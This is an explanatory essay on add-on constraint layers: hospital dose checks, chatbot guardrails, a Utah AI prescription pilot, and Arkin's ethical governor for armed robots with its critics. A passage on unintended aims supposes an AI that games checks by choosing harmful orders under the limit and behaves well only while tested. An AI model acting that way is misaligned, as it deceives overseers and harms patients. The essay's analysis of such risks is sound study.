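# Can an add-on constraint layer make an unreliable but capable AI system acceptable to deploy?

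## What is an add-on constraint layer, and what would it have to change?

A constraint layer is a separate component added to a capable system to keep it within limits. It inspects the system's inputs, outputs or planned actions, and can block, change or reroute them without changing the system itself. The system without its layer is the base system, or the base model if it is a language model. For example, hospitals put dose limits on the pumps that deliver intravenous drugs, and AI companies put filters around chatbots, which they usually call guardrails. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" to stop armed robots from taking lethal actions that break coded rules.

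Add-on constraint layers appeal to people with a useful but unreliable system because a filter is usually quicker to build than a trustworthy system. But a layer improves the case for deployment only if it removes enough of the harm that was preventing it. Whether it does depends on where the harm comes from and how much of it people will accept.

Suppose a hospital has a drug-dosing assistant, a language model that reads patients' records and writes medication orders. A short program, the constraint layer, checks the dose in each order against a table of maximum doses. If the dose is too high, the program holds the order and sends it to a pharmacist. This handover is the layer's fallback, which is what happens when a layer intervenes. Other layers refuse or stop. If the assistant misplaces a decimal point and orders 50 milligrams of intravenous morphine for a patient who should get 5, the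 program holds the order. But suppose the assistant confuses two similar names and orders hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, for a patient who needs hydralazine for high blood pressure. The dose, 25 milligrams, is ordinary for either drug, so the order goes through.

### Where a layer can sit

A layer in front of the base system screens requests. In the hospital, it might reject a request that lacks the patient's weight. A layer behind the base system screens its output, as the maximum-dose check does. According to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), most production language model systems filter both the user's prompt and the model's response, and each filter needs its own run of a separate guard model. The guard is often a classifier, a smaller trained model that predicts whether a request or response belongs to a forbidden class. Unlike a lookup table, a classifier can misclassify a case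 that its makers thought they had covered.

A layer can also sit between a decision and the machinery that carries it out, as it does in many infusion pumps. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* (Waterson, Al-Jaber and colleagues, 2020) describes pumps with soft limits, which a nurse can override after a warning, and hard limits, which a nurse cannot override. These limits apply no matter who or what chose the dose. But the pump needs the drug's name to apply them, and at the large Riyadh hospital in the study, staff started only 74% of 1.4 million infusions from the pump's drug library. For the rest, the pump had no record of which drug it was delivering, so it could not apply that drug's limits.

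The last place the layer can act is on permissions, where it sets in advance what the base system may access at all. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, give the example of vincristine, a cancer drug that is usually fatal if injected into the spine. Some hospitals have removed the spinal route from the ordering menu, so there is no dangerous order for a check to catch. Permissions can also restrict users. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, uses the term "access safeguards" for measures that keep dangerous people from reaching the system.

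Real deployments mix these kinds of layer. Since January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has renewed prescriptions in Utah under a waiver of state law. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* describes a permissions layer, a list of about 190 permitted drugs that excludes controlled substances, injectables and short antibiotic courses. Software then screens each renewal for allergies and interactions before it goes to the pharmacy. If it flags a problem, the patient goes to a physician.

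### Adding a layer or retraining the system

The alternative is to change the base system. Developers of language models do this by training the model on people's ratings of its answers, or by adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on the model and train it to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters" and treats external layers as a second line of defence.

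Retraining the dosing assistant on many more correct orders would probably make it confuse names and misplace decimals less often. The check can do nothing about confused names, because it acts only on what it measures. But nobody could find the maximum dose of morphine inside the retrained model, or show that it will never produce a 50-milligram order. A pharmacist can read the check's table, test it with a few orders per drug, and correct it the same afternoon, even if the hospital rents the model and can't retrain it.

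A constraint layer that is easy to correct is also easy to weaken. Co and colleagues tested a commercial database of medication checks as shipped, with every alert on, and it flagged 94% of a standard set of unsafe orders. Hospitals that had installed the same product averaged 66% in 2018. Their scores ranged from zero to 100% in every category of check, which Co and colleagues take as a sign that some hospitals had switched off certain checks or that the checks were working badly there. Two of the five authors work for the vendor, which has an interest in blaming the hospitals rather than the product, but the spread among hospitals with the same product is hard to explain any other way.

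A layer also leaves the base system's abilities unchanged, so if the check is removed, the tenfold overdoses return at the old rate. The effects of training can be undone too, at least where outsiders can modify the model. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples undid "unlearning", a technique for removing harmful knowledge from a model. Most developers therefore use both retraining and added layers, hoping that one will catch what the other misses.

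### Error, misuse and unintended aims

A harmful order can come about because the base system made a mistake, because a person misused it, or because the system has aims that its makers did not intend. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report draws much the same lines, with malicious use in one category and both unreliability and loss of control in another. (It has a further category for systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, which no check on a single system's orders could do much about.)

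Mistakes are the easiest problem for a constraint layer to handle, because they aren't attempts to get around it. If a misplaced decimal point puts a number above the maximum, the check stops it. But many mistakes don't show up in the quantity that the check measures. In the hospitals that Co and colleagues studied, order checks flagged about 80% of excessive doses in 2018 but only 36% of drugs that were unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis. Dose-limit software can't detect the wrong drug or the wrong patient, so it can prevent only some intravenous medication errors on its own. Waterson and colleagues give 28% as the generally accepted share. They suspect this is somewhat low (the lead author works for a pump maker), but their reason has little to do with dose limits. Staff at the Riyadh hospital cancelled 10,017 wrong drug selections in a year, on average 27 seconds after making them,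 and Waterson and colleagues credit clear drug names on the pump's screen with helping staff notice.

Observers on hospital wards have found even less benefit. One survey, which *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* summarises, found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong medication, and estimated that pumps with dose limits would have prevented only one of these errors. A rate can be wrong for the patient and still be within the limits for the drug. Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, checked 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts and found errors in 10.3% of those with such pumps and 10.8% of those without. The study did not assign pumps at random, so wards may have kept them for the harder cases. Still, this is a poor result for a layer that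 many people had recommended as a remedy for this kind of error.

The problem also arises outside medicine. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents that run computer infrastructure, points out that a guardrail trained to recognise harmful content may allow a routine command to prune a database. The command is dangerous only because the backup has failed, and the command's wording doesn't show that.

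Misuse is harder to prevent than accidents because the person chooses the order with the check in mind. Someone who wants opioids to sell can invent a complaint and order an ordinary dose, which doesn't exceed the maximum. If the check does block a request, the person learns from the refusal and can try something else. So a check that stops 99% of accidental overdoses may stop far fewer deliberate ones, and testing on accidents won't show how many fewer. To find out, developers use red teaming, meaning authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 report rates content filters as very effective at reducing both accidents and misuse, but adds that they remain vulnerable to attacks designed to make them fail.

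An AI system may also develop an aim its makers did not intend. Suppose the makers trained the assistant to keep patients' reported pain low, and it came to favour heavy sedation because sedated patients report very little. It could do this without making a slip or receiving an improper request, and every order might be within the limits. A more capable system might also anticipate the check and choose harmful orders that pass it, or behave well only while someone is testing it. The 2026 report notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. The maximum-dose check still blocks a 50-milligram order whatever the aim behind it, but it does not prevent harm from orders under the limit, and a system with the wrong aim may do most of its harm through such orders.

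A layer's miss rate, the share of harmful cases it lets through, therefore differs between accidental overdoses, wrong drugs and deliberate abuse. The rate for deliberate abuse tends to rise as people learn what gets past the layer.

### Three meanings of "acceptable"

Some invented numbers show what the check would have to change. Say that in every 10,000 orders the assistant produces 10 dangerous overdoses and 10 wrong drugs, that the check catches every overdose and no wrong drug, and that nobody is misusing the system. If *r* is how often the base system produces a given kind of harm, and *m* is the layer's miss rate for that kind, then the harm that remains is the sum of *r* × *m* over all the kinds:

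10 × 0 + 10 × 1 = 10 harmful orders in 10,000, down from 20.

Whether halving the harm makes the assistant acceptable depends on the hospital's standard. If the standard is a fixed limit of 5 harmful orders in 10,000, the assistant fails with or without the check. If the standard is risk no worse than the present alternative, and the hospital's doctors make 15 such mistakes in 10,000 orders, the assistant is acceptable only with the check. If the standard is that benefits outweigh risk, the hospital has to weigh 10 harmful orders against quicker treatment and the hours that doctors save. It also has to count the check's false positives, which are harmless orders that it blocks. For example, a patient long used to morphine may need a dose above the table's maximum. False positives can add up. The Riyadh pumps logged 290,807 alerts in a year, more than one for every four infusions that staff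 ran from the drug library.

A fixed limit is the easiest of the three to apply if someone has set one, but few have been set for the most capable AI models. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 update found that AI companies' safety frameworks lack clear methods for defining acceptable risk, and that their thresholds are often implicit in the measures a company chooses.

Comparing the system with the present alternative avoids that problem but raises the question of which alternative to use. Utah's case for Doctronic relied on such a comparison. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), company data showed that the chatbot's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure harm, since the remaining cases could be trivial or fatal. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that every refill calls for a fresh clinical decision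 about doses, side effects and new interactions. The board was comparing the chatbot with a doctor who does all of that each time. The chatbot would look better if the alternative were a patient who cannot get an appointment and runs out of tablets. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that a physician approves every renewal in the pilot's first phase, which makes the physician the most important layer for now. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that in July 2026 the company expected to move soon to fully automated refills. The drug list and the automated screening would then have to replace the physician's check.

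Weighing benefits against risks takes the most into account, but it is also the easiest approach to abuse, because the people who benefit may not be the people who get the wrong drug. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that developers should justify such trade-offs to the people affected, or to representatives such as regulators, as part of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators adopted the practice in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and it later spread to railways, offshore oil and other industries where failures can kill people.

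## How was an armed robot's ethical governor meant to work?

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor was meant to keep a robot's use of lethal force within the laws of war and the orders for its mission. Arkin developed it at the Georgia Institute of Technology with money from the US Army Research Office. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, call it a "bolt-on component" between the robot's controller, which proposes actions, and its actuators, which steer the vehicle and fire the weapons. They named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engines, which kept an engine from running too fast.

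The controller is the base system. Let *P* be everything the robot could do in a given situation, and let *U* be the part of *P* that consists of unethical lethal responses. The design requires that no response in *U* ever reaches the actuators. So if the controller proposes a response *ρ*, the governor's output *g*(*ρ*) is:

*g*(*ρ*) = ∅ if *ρ* is in *U*, and *g*(*ρ*) = *ρ* otherwise.

The null response, ∅, means that the robot does not fire. In a later paper, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner's *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, the governor can also substitute an acceptable alternative. The governor needs coded rules and evidence about the target to determine whether a response belongs to *U*.

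### Prohibitions and obligations

Prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, come from the laws of war or from the rules of engagement, which are a military's orders about when its troops may use force. Obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged," specify when the robot must attack and come only from the rules of engagement.

Each rule has a plain-language description for the operator and a logical form for the software. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies if the robot has identified its target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. The software stores the laws of war permanently, and any change to them needs two-key permission. The rules of engagement can differ between missions.

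The robot may attack only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, argue that permission alone is too weak a basis for lethal force. Requiring an obligation also makes it easier to hold somebody responsible, because an operator has to read and accept each obligation before the mission. And if nobody has written a rule that calls for an attack, the robot holds its fire by default.

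### The order of the checks

When the controller proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It gathers evidence. Software turns data from the sensors, the mission plan and outside intelligence into statements such as "the target is within the kill zone", meaning the area where the mission allows attacks. The robot's perception has to supply a category for each target, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty. If the certainty falls below the mission's threshold, the robot may not attack, though it could manoeuvre for a better look.
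2. It checks the prohibitions. If even one applies, the robot may not attack.
3. It checks the obligations. At least one has to call for force.
4. It searches for a proportionate way to attack, by comparing weapons and the positions from which the robot could release them.
5. It permits the attack or suppresses it. If it suppresses the attack, the robot goes back to its mission. When a prohibition is the reason, the governor reports which one to the robot's planning software and the operator. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot asks friendly forces to take a prisoner.

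The governor gathers new evidence every time the controller proposes an action, so a target can stop being legitimate from one moment to the next.

A military lawyer could read the prohibitions one at a time. But a prohibition applies only if the evidence triggers it. If the map omits a cemetery and the sensors don't recognise it, the governor has no evidence of a landmark, and the prohibition that protects landmarks will not stop the attack.

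The search for a proportionate attack is harder to check, because it trades the value of the target against harm to bystanders. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and considers every release position from which that weapon would do so. It discards any position that would break a prohibition. For the rest, it estimates damage to buildings and the number of casualties, a total that the code labels "carnage", and keeps the position with the lowest total. It then compares the expected collateral damage with a limit that depends on the target's military necessity, a score from 1 to 5 for how much the target matters:

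| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High (in effect, no limit) |

Arkin and his co-authors used these hypothetical values to run the prototype and did not propose them for real use. If the damage would be over the limit, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no available weapon keeps the damage within the limit, it suppresses the attack.

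The search is based on a principle from the philosopher Michael Walzer, which Arkin and colleagues call double intention. An older principle, double effect, excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, as long as they are proportionate. Walzer also requires the attacker to try to reduce them. The published algorithm only partly applies his principle, because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable release position. In the prototype's invented figures, a 500-pound bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can kill noncombatants within 2,000 feet, while a Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and a radius of 20 feet. Once the governor finds an acceptable position for the bomb, it doesn't check whether the missile would kill fewer noncombatants.

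### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin and his co-authors demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulator. A simulated drone flies over two kill zones with orders to hunt for enemy troops and vehicles. Its controller tries to attack every enemy it identifies. The area has no important targets, so military necessity has a value of 2.

In the first scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the controller proposes an attack. The governor records that the target is an identified group of soldiers, that it is inside the kill zone, and that it is near a cultural landmark, because the software classes the cemetery as one. The prohibition on attacking cultural property applies, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason without checking the obligations or looking for a weapon to use.

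The scenario is loosely based on a real event. In July 2006, the US military considered bombing more than 100 Taliban insurgents in southern Afghanistan but decided against it after establishing that they were in a cemetery, according to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*. NBC News reported that officers were frustrated because their rules of engagement barred the attack. So the simulated governor made the same decision that people had made without one. Defence officials also said they could not promise to avoid such sites every time, because militants often take cover in them, but the coded prohibition has no exception for such cases.

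In the second scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No rule prohibits attacking the convoy itself, and one rule requires the drone to engage enemy convoys. The governor then searches for a position to release a 500-pound bomb. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital, because the laws of war prohibit that, and positions that would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a target of this value. Once it finds a position that spares both buildings, it permits the strike, although the people in the taxi may die.

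The hospital and the apartment building both survive, but the hospital is much better protected because the prohibition on hitting it applies however important the target is. The apartment building depends on the limit for collateral damage, and the table sets no limit at a military necessity of 5. The governor could then permit a strike that hit the building if no less harmful position were available. The taxi's passengers depend on the same table. At a necessity of 1, it would forbid even low collateral damage, so the governor would have to find a way to attack without causing any, or not attack. People have to decide beforehand how many bystanders a convoy is worth, and the governor applies their decision.

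### What the simulations left out

The simulations show that the rules produce the intended result when the evidence is correct. They don't give a miss rate for a real battlefield, because in both scenarios the drone has already identified the enemy correctly. The 2009 report calls accurate target identification a major assumption of the research. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner repeat the assumption and add that such accuracy was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations", though they expected robots to eventually identify targets better than people do.

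Arkin and his co-authors also made the controller in the simulations unrealistically aggressive. It attacked every enemy so that the governor would have something to stop. They expected a deployed robot's controller to have ethical constraints of its own, and they described the governor as a way to force a second opinion before lethal action. The demonstration is therefore weak support for putting a governor on a controller that nobody trusts. Critics have raised broader objections, including to the assumption about targets.

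Another component, the ethical adaptor, was to deal with attacks that the governor had permitted but that turned out worse than expected. In Arkin and colleagues' account, the robot compares the damage after each strike with its estimate beforehand. If the damage is worse by more than a set margin, the robot adds to a running total called "guilt", using this formula:

guilt = *a* × (*β* − *θ*)

Here *β* is a weighted count of friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties and any civilian harm beyond what the target justified, and *θ* is the robot's threshold. The factor *a* runs from 0 to 1 and is lower for more important missions, so the same mistake adds less guilt in those missions. As total guilt rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive, until the robot can only do jobs such as reconnaissance. In one simulated mission, the robot predicted no civilian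 harm, but the bomb killed two noncombatants and badly damaged a building, which raised the robot's guilt. The adaptor can prevent a robot from repeating a mistake like this, but only after at least one bad strike.

### Who can overrule the governor

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had argued that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan replied with a "responsibility advisor", a program that makes an operator accept responsibility before the robot leaves. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and chooses from missions that a commander has approved. The program then displays the obligations in plain language, along with relevant cases from the news, and the operator has to accept each obligation separately. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed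 since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission, and the program passes the rules to the governor.

In a modest test of this program, an experimenter played a new user and set up two missions, one based on the cemetery and the other on video of an Apache helicopter crew ordered to kill a wounded man. The program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions both times. The test did not measure whether operators who see these screens make better decisions or just click through them.

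People can also overrule the governor during the mission. One operator can stop an attack immediately, without reading an explanation first. Allowing an attack that the governor has forbidden takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior. The operator first has to read and tick off every rule that the attack may violate, and the system then notifies higher authorities. Arkin and colleagues then no longer regard the robot as autonomous, but as an extension of the soldiers who overrode the governor, and those soldiers carry full responsibility.

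Arkin and colleagues did not recommend using this override and suggested it may be wise to leave it out, so that the robot "can only err on the side of not firing". Leaving it out would be safer, both because people might abuse the override and because of how it works. It reverses whatever the governor has decided (the software combines the two settings with an exclusive OR). Suppose an operator overrides the governor's permission in order to stop an attack, and new evidence then leads the governor to forbid the attack as well. If the override is still on and nobody has to confirm it again, it now reverses the prohibition, and the robot can fire. Separate controls for stopping and allowing an attack would avoid this problem.

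### Would a governed robot behave better than a soldier?

Arkin did not expect robots to behave perfectly. His standard was the present alternative, which he took to be human soldiers. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, gives six reasons why robots could do better:

- A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.
- It could have better sensors than a person.
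- It need not have emotions such as fear and anger.
- It need not share the human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It could combine information from many sources faster.
- It could watch the soldiers around it and report violations, which might deter them.

Almost all of these advantages come from using robots in general, not from the governor. The governor would apply the rules without anger, but it couldn't improve the sensors or the software that identifies targets. Arkin himself counts distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

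Arkin relies heavily on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq for the human side of the comparison. Harben (2007) reports in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* that the survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, and that about 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Arkin adds that 17% thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and that 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

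These results are disturbing, but they are only loosely connected to what the governor does. The 10% figure covers needless damage to property and hitting or kicking people. The governor restrains only lethal force, and an armed drone wouldn't hit or kick people even without one. Many of the other answers are about attitudes. Wood (2007), in *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*, reports that the army's acting surgeon general said the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That was generous, given how many admitted to mistreatment, but the survey still doesn't measure how often soldiers kill unlawfully.

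Arkin's other evidence has problems too. He cites a study of Vietnam veterans in which a third of the men who saw moderate combat, and all of those who saw heavy combat, had witnessed atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These acts are closer to the harm a governor might prevent, but the study counts witnesses together with killers. He also cites S. L. A. Marshall's finding that only 15% of a group of American soldiers in the Second World War had fired at the enemy during an engagement. *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) notes that Marshall's figures have been controversial since he published them in 1947. Even if the figure is right, it does little to show that robots would obey the laws of war better, because a soldier who doesn't shoot hasn't broken them.

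Soldiers' behaviour can also improve. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied an army brigade in Iraq whose leaders ran discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about clips from war films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6% of a random sample of soldiers said they had needlessly damaged or destroyed private property, compared with 5.0% of a second sample about three months after it. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the second sample was taken later in the brigade's deployment, so the training may not account for all of the improvement. Still, a robot that behaves better than the soldiers of 2006 might not behave better than well-trained soldiers.

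Matching soldiers' ethical standards may not be enough. Arkin's project also ran an online survey of roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reports that 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. The typical respondent was a young man who already had a positive attitude to robots.

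## Which objections to the ethical governor hold?

Some objections to the governor concern the information it receives, and others concern its rules and the people who write them. A few would apply even to a governor that never made a mistake, because they are objections to letting a machine kill at all.

### Errors in what the robot perceives

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey has long argued that robots cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians. A governor does little to solve this problem, because it gets its evidence from the same sensors and software as the controller. If the robot mistakes a farmer carrying a metal tube for a soldier carrying a rifle, the controller proposes an attack, and the governor allows it because the target is classified as a combatant and no prohibition applies. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes both a system and its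 check fail.

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, describes how hard it is for a robot to distinguish a rifle from a folded umbrella while it is moving, from any angle and in poor light. The robot also has to recognise and count unarmed people, including children, to estimate how many an attack would kill. Better cameras and software would help with all of this, but they would help less where the same object can mean different things. In some places men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and a tank in a playground may be there for children to climb on. An unconscious soldier may look just like one lying in ambush, and a warship that has lost its guns may look the same on radar as one that can still fight.

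Arkin answers that perception will improve and that a robot can hold its fire when it is unsure. This works only if the robot is unsure in the right cases. Sparrow doubts that it would be, because if we can't trust a machine to make a judgement, we also can't trust it to notice when its judgement is unreliable. That goes too far, since a spelling checker can flag an unfamiliar word without identifying the intended one. But it accepts "form" where the writer meant "from", and the robot's worst mistakes would be of this kind. If the software is 99% certain that the tube is a rifle, a certainty threshold won't stop the robot from firing at the farmer. Designing the robot to ask a human operator in difficult cases has the same weakness. It also gives up the speed and the independence from radio links that make autonomous weapons attractive to armies.

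A better answer is to limit where the robot operates, which Sparrow largely accepts. Submarine warfare involves few civilians, and tanks, aircraft and air defences are much easier to recognise than insurgents. He thinks robots might be more reliable than people in such settings, although they would still struggle to recognise an enemy who had surrendered or could no longer fight. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, gives the example of the Phalanx, an automated gun that defends ships. The commander lets it fire freely only when any fast, missile-like object is almost certain to be hostile. Similarly, a commander could release an autonomous aircraft over an area of ocean that only the enemy's navy is likely to occupy.

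Nathan Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, makes this a general argument. He thinks it makes no sense to call a weapon reliable or unreliable in itself, because reliability depends on the task, the setting and the user. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps clearing out the sand. An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area and usually can't distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If it is fired where there are both, it may hit the civilian one. Wood blames the person who fired it, since the missile did what it always does. He also suggests that a fully autonomous system could clear an enemy trench, within strict limits of place and time. Soldiers may already shell such a trench without making a new judgement for each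 shell.

Wood's argument is a good reply to the claim that autonomous weapons are always indiscriminate, but it doesn't show that any particular weapon is reliable enough for any particular task. It also depends heavily on the user's ability to predict what the weapon will encounter. A user who fires an anti-radiation missile has to know what will be transmitting over the next few minutes. Sending a drone to hunt over a kill zone for hours requires predicting who will be there, which could include mourners at a funeral that begins after the drone takes off.

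In most of these examples, the protection also comes from the commander's choice of place and time, and a governor adds very little. A boundary on a map is a permissions layer, and it works even if the system can't tell a soldier from a farmer. The governor would matter most in towns and villages where soldiers and civilians mix, but its evidence would be worst there.

### Can rules capture the laws of war?

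Even if the robot's perception were perfect, the governor would still have to apply the principle of proportionality, which forbids attacks that would do too much harm to civilians for the military advantage they bring. Sparrow points out that how much harm is too much depends on what destroying the target would achieve, whether there are other ways to achieve it, what will happen if the attackers wait, and whether they will get another chance. Arkin's prototype reduces the target's value to a military-necessity score. If the target is a convoy and a bridge collapse stops it from reaching the front, the score will be out of date, and the governor may allow more civilian deaths than destroying the convoy would now justify.

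Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer making these judgements without human-level general intelligence. Predictions about what computers can't do have often been wrong, and Müller reasonably treats compliance with the law as an empirical question. But a governor that could judge military advantage would lose much of the appeal of a separate layer. A lawyer can read Arkin's prohibitions, but couldn't check a system that weighs up a whole battlefield just by reading it, so the governor's judgements would need checking too.

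### Matthias and the steam engine

The most direct attack on Arkin's design came from Andreas Matthias, a philosopher who worked as a software developer for more than a decade. Arkin and colleagues named the ethical governor after the governor of a steam engine, and Matthias (2011) argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* that this comparison is "dangerously misleading". He gave concrete examples the next year in a German interview, Reisener and Lehr's *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012). The title means that autonomous war robots would be justifiable only in an alternative universe.

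Matthias's most practical argument is that an army has a conflict of interest over the governor. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, because an engine that runs too fast can wreck itself. An army wants to win, and an impartial rule will sometimes help the enemy. Yet the army writes the rules of engagement, pays the programmers and keeps the code secret, so no outsider can check that the robot follows the rules. Matthias concludes that effective control is impossible under Arkin's proposal.

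Armies have reasons to obey the laws of war even when doing so means losing a target, so "impossible" is too strong. Their commanders may face prosecution, their allies may withdraw support, and the enemy may retaliate in kind. The American officers who had to leave the Taliban funeral alone were frustrated, but they complied. Matthias's argument still shows that an army's own assurance is poor evidence that its governor works. He says that anyone serious about moral robots would have independent outsiders design the moral software and let the public read the code. Müller disagrees with Matthias about almost everything else, but he too wants binding technical standards, and he would make it a war crime to manufacture weapons that break them. If all the code were published, an enemy could learn the rules and use them to avoid attack, but independent inspectors could read the code without publishing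 it.

Matthias also objects to the idea of morality that the comparison with a steam engine's governor suggests. As the engine speeds up, weights on the governor swing outwards and partly close the valve, which slows the engine towards a set speed. Matthias argues that moral behaviour does not consist of correcting deviations from a "reference" action in this way, and that conscience and dissent are central to it.

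The point about correction mostly fails as a criticism of Arkin's software. The governor blocks actions that belong to a forbidden set rather than steering the robot towards an ideal action, so it doesn't need a theory of the best action. (The ethical adaptor, which disables weapons after bad strikes, is closer to a feedback loop.) The governor doesn't need a conscience either. Slocombe and Dennis (2021), who discuss governor modules for AI in general, distinguish a moral entity from a "rule-conformist". Someone who wants fewer civilian deaths can settle for a rule-conformist, provided that the rules are good and the robot perceives its surroundings correctly.

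The objection about dissent is much stronger. In the interview, Matthias recalls Germans who refused orders under the Nazis and soldiers in the Arab Spring who would not shoot at their fellow citizens. A governed robot would refuse only what its rules already forbade, and a dictator would choose the rules. If the rules protected hospitals, the robot could refuse an order to bomb one, perhaps more dependably than a frightened soldier. The independence that lets some soldiers refuse criminal orders also lets others commit crimes against orders. Replacing soldiers with governed robots would probably reduce crimes by individuals but weaken a defence against crimes that governments order, so whether the exchange is good depends on the government.

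Finally, Matthias accuses Arkin of confusing laws, rules of engagement and moral rules. In the interview, he cites a set of rules from the Kosovo conflict that Arkin quotes in a book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack. Another makes enemy aircraft over enemy territory legitimate targets. Matthias reads the second rule as covering airliners, which would contradict the first.

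This contradiction would do little harm in Arkin's design. Because any prohibition is enough to stop an attack, a robot that recognised the airliner as civilian would hold its fire regardless of the other rule. But the general complaint is fair. An army can write rules of engagement for diplomatic reasons, and the law can permit attacks that many people would consider wrong. The governor can show that an attack complied with the coded rules, but compliance doesn't make the attack right. Removing "ethical" from the governor's name would address much of this objection.

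It would not deal with Matthias's worry that experiments like Arkin's could settle moral questions ad hoc, away from public scrutiny. Before an army could use such a governor, for example, somebody would have to replace Arkin's hypothetical limits on collateral damage with real ones.

### Who would answer for a wrongful killing?

Sparrow's argument from 2007 begins with an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. If a person had done this, there would be a trial for war crimes. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, set out why Sparrow thinks there is nobody to try:

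- The designers built a machine that learns from experience, so they could not predict or control what it would do.
- The commander gave it orders, but is no more responsible when it departs from them than when a human subordinate disobeys.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow concludes that armies must not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each wrongful killing. Matthias had earlier named the lack of such a person the "responsibility gap". He compares it to an earthquake that destroys a properly constructed building, where no one is to blame.

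The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the claim about the machine, arguing that future robots may have beliefs, desires and values of their own. That argument doesn't apply to Arkin's robot, whose "guilt" is a number that switches off its weapons.

Simpson and Müller have a better reply. They argue that responsibility stays with the people who send the robot to fight. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can act for reasons but can't fully answer for what they do. Simpson and Müller point out that this leaves no gap in responsibility, because Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, even if they are nearly competent.

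Simpson and Müller do accept a smaller gap, and they illustrate it with a bridge. If the bridge collapses because a driver took a 7-ton truck over its 5-ton limit, the driver is to blame, or the builder is if the cause was too much sand in the concrete. But if everyone did their job and a once-in-300-years flood brings the bridge down, nobody is to blame, because making every bridge that strong would waste money that could do more good elsewhere. Engineers build to a tolerance level, which is the degree of reliability a system is required to have. Simpson and Müller think a robot could have one too. For example, it might be permissible to use a robot that attacked one noncombatant for every 100 combatants, and nobody would then be to blame for the noncombatants' deaths.

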